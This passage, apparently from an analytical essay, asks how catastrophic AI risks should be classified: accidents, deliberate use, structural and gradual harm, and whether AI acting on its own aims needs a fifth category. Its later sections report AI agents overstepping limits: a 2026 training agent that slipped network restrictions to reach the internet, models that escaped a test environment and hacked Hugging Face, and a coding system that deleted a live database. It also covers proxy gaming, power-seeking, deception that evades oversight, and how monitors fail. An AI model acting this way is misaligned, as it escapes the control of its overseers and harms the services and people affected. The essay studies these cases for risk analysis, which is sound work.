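The figures are this state's gains and losses. Each state does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both deploy and both lose four units. If one leader becomes more cautious and goes back to testing, the accident risk halves, but that state now loses five units instead of four, so its generals will want to reverse the policy.

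This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that changing one person's behaviour often leaves the risk much the same. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where knowing why the slope became so steep may be more useful than knowing what set it off. In the example, only an agreement that binds both states, or something that shrinks the advantage of going first, would change the outcome. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who made a similar point about autonomous weapons. He said the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and the speed of the adversaries' machines put the United States at a disadvantage.

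Structure can also matter when AI plays no part in the fighting. If states fear that AI can find their submarines and mobile missiles, they may feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Under the four categories, the resulting war could be classed as inadvertent or deliberate, depending on what the leaders intended. Neither label includes the fact that almost any leader in their position would have faced the same pressure.

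"Structural" is a problematic category because nearly every disaster has incentives behind it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that a category for cases where those incentives are especially important would have vague boundaries, and that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse. It therefore seems better to record competitive pressure as a cause within each case than to make it a separate category alongside "accidental". The Uber crash would then be an accident with a competitive cause, and an investigator could search for other accidents like it.

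### Harm that builds up slowly

Sorting a case by the start of its causal chain assumes that the chain has a start. Suppose a warning centre employs officers who can assess an attack without AI, and each year 10% of those remaining retire or lose the skill and are not replaced. After 20 years, about 12% (0.9^20) are left, though no single retirement was a mistake worth investigating. Then the software fails and nobody can check it. Under the four categories, this is an accident that began with the software, which leaves out the two decades in which the centre lost its ability to cope with such a failure.

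The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. One large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs, which briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Prices fell and recovered within half an hour. The seven-dimension paper uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the collapse took minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. It is a limited precedent, since prices recovered and nobody lost control of the economy.

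Incident databases tend to miss slow harm too. Hoffmann points out that some harms, such as the effect on education of relying too much on AI, seldom appear as separate incidents. The database also depends on journalists, who prefer dramatic stories. A classification based on recorded incidents will therefore tend to understate slow harm, even if it includes a category for it.

Much gradual harm is outside the scope of the four categories because it does not involve mass death, though people can suffer greatly from losing their jobs or their influence over government. The omission matters more when gradual change removes a safeguard against a nuclear or biological disaster, as in the warning centre. A yearly drill without the software would reveal that loss long before an accident did.

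### What the experts could estimate

The choice of categories also limits what a survey can find out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of 24 risks, used the repository's list of subjects rather than its causal scheme. The study used the Delphi method to survey 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own.

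To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Some had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried about AI.

Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The "catastrophic" threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion was part of a scale covering ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some existing risks cost more than that each year. The change left a $50 billion loss too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

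These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 with current practices (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
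| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The estimates also cannot be added together to get the combined risk. Taken at face value, they mean that the chance of at least one of these five catastrophes could be anywhere from 21.5%, if the other four only ever happened alongside the most likely one, to 89.9%, if no two ever happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk and warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

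None of the figures can be assigned to one of the four categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" comes closest to deliberate use, because it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that this risk includes both government weapons programmes and lone attackers. The risk also combines nuclear, biological and conventional weapons with malware. A 21% risk over five years is about 4.6% a year, far above the 0.3% that biosecurity experts gave for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The two figures need not conflict, since a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count towards the 21%.

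"Dangerous capabilities" is even harder to classify, because it covers harm from malicious people, from AI systems with the wrong goals, and from AI systems that simply fail. A government could not tell from the 21.5% figure whether to spend money on police, alignment research or better testing. "Competitive dynamics" can be both a catastrophe and a cause of others, so the same harm may be counted twice.

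The survey is useful evidence that many specialists are very worried and think ordinary precautions would help, but it is weaker evidence about how likely mass death is. An earlier forecasting tournament produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. These are lower than the survey's partly because the tournament used a much stricter definition, counting only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

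### An agent that went online

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet without permission. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent's task involved searching, and it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the company's network restrictions and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The company's safety argument had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

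A more harmful incident had occurred in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the separate, earlier pause that followed this incident.

Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but they are hard to classify using the three questions. No person intended the agent to go online in September, which suggests an accident. But the agent selected that step from the ones available to it, unlike a failing chip that turns a zero into a two.

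The IANS account contains no evidence that the agent was pursuing anything beyond its search task. It may have used a forbidden method to do the task its trainers had given it. A system with an aim that nobody gave it would be a bigger problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways such an aim could arise. In proxy gaming, a system optimises a flawed measure of what people want. For example, a system told to reduce the number of reported disease outbreaks might discourage reporting. In goal drift, a system's goals change as it adapts to new circumstances. A system might also seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

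### How much control is lost

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify loss of control by its results instead of by intention. They use two measures: severity, or how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. These give three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
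- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

Governments use definitions of loss of control that set different thresholds. A European Union code of practice includes any inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report included only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing. That case arguably meets the European definition but not the stricter one. The September incident looks similar,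 because OpenAI could still stop the run. On the Apollo scale, it would be a deviation at most.

The scale rests on little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. Of those 12, two involved engineered pandemics, one involved a large war, and four involved human extinction. They also used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a disaster that was severe but brief, or mild but almost impossible to stop. Severity and persistence are still worth distinguishing.

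Events at the same point on this scale can belong to different categories. For example, a bounded loss of control could begin with a software fault, an attacker or an AI system pursuing its own aim.

### The case for calling it an accident

If an AI system causes a catastrophe while pursuing an aim nobody assigned it, the four-part list counts the catastrophe as accidental, because the people responsible for the system intended neither the act nor its result. Stix and colleagues similarly treat misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those its makers wanted, as a kind of malfunction, and the International AI Safety Report also classifies loss of control as a malfunction. RAND and SIPRI already count an officer's firing without orders as accidental, even though the officer means to fire.

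The label also directs attention to people who could have prevented the harm, such as those who trained the system or gave it access to a laboratory. OpenAI responded to the September incident eight days later with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

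The word "accident" is arguably useful in ordinary conversation too. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, finds that newcomers who hear about AI killing everyone tend to assume that somebody wanted it to, however often he says otherwise, and "accident" corrects that assumption. Another researcher, Rob Bensinger, would use the word even if a would-be dictator lost control of an AI, because the dictator's plans would have made no difference to the outcome.

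Byrnes and Bensinger were replying to *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, and that a known side effect is not an accident. He also worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be careless. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

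Shah is right about the word "accidental", which doesn't rule out negligence. Krueger's point about incentives is stronger, but it applies equally to the Uber crash. It is a reason to record the competitive pressure behind an accident, whether or not the system had its own aim.

### The case for calling it deliberate

An AI system that pursues an aim can respond to obstacles, as a human attacker can and a failing chip cannot. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 out of every 1,000 kinds of harmful action. A fault that produces one harmful action at random has a 0.1% chance of getting through. A system that tries 1,000 different actions, each with the same independent chance, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of getting at least one through. Engineers who measured only random faults would badly underestimate the danger.

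The MIT repository's definition supports this view, because it counts an expected result of an AI system's goal as intentional, whether or not the system is conscious or understands that killing is wrong. The seven-dimension paper is more cautious. It lists intent as "variable" for a sudden loss of control, on the grounds that an AI system only has to be competent enough to carry out a catastrophic plan.

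The Federation of American Scientists uses a national security formula that defines risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A threat normally comes from an actor with intentions and capabilities, and a vulnerability is a weakness the actor exploits. The federation thinks the boundary between the two may blur if AI becomes powerful and autonomous, because weak oversight could turn the AI system itself into a threat. It advises policymakers to state whether a proposal treats humans, AI systems or both as the relevant actors.

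But "deliberate use" in the four-part list means the owner of a system chose the harm. If an AI system attacked another country without its own government's approval, calling the attack deliberate could encourage retaliation against leaders who had not chosen it. Deterrence, the usual way to prevent deliberate use, is also poorly suited to this case, because nobody knows what threat could be made against an AI system with an unfamiliar goal, or whether the threat would affect it.

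### A fifth category?

A president under attack can usually assume after an ordinary accident that the other country's leaders did not choose to fire and will not fire again, but neither assumption is safe after a deliberate attack. If an AI system has acted on its own aim, the leaders did not choose the attack, but another may well follow unless somebody stops the system. Neither existing label covers this combination, which is the best reason for a separate category.

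Prevention would also differ. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where an organisation uses an AI system, what the system can affect, and what it has permission to do. For example, a laboratory could let an agent design experiments but not order materials or run the equipment unsupervised. These limits resemble the rules that stop an officer from launching a missile alone. The limits on AI systems would protect against ordinary faults too, but a system with its own aim also needs monitoring designed for the possibility that it will try something new.

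Hendrycks and colleagues already have a category for AI systems that act on their own, which they call "rogue AIs". In the new row, the answers to the three questions would be that the system chose the act, that it may or may not have sought the catastrophic result, and that the aim was its own.

It is hard to tell when a case belongs in that category. An investigator might see the same harmful action whether a system had a hidden goal or had merely misread its instructions. Stix and colleagues expect that such misreadings would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. A company might also prefer to blame the system's goals rather than its own testing. Any record of the case would therefore have to include people's decisions to train and deploy the system.

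A workable test would be whether the system changes its behaviour to keep pursuing an aim after its owner tries to stop it. This test relies more on conduct, which investigators can observe, than on what the system "really" wants. By this test, the September incident was an accident, since nothing in the public account suggests that the agent carried on after OpenAI stopped the run.

The test would fail for a system that only appeared to be under control. Hendrycks and colleagues include this form of deception among the dangers of rogue AI. Investigators might record several accidents as unrelated before they discovered that the system had been pursuing the same aim in all of them.
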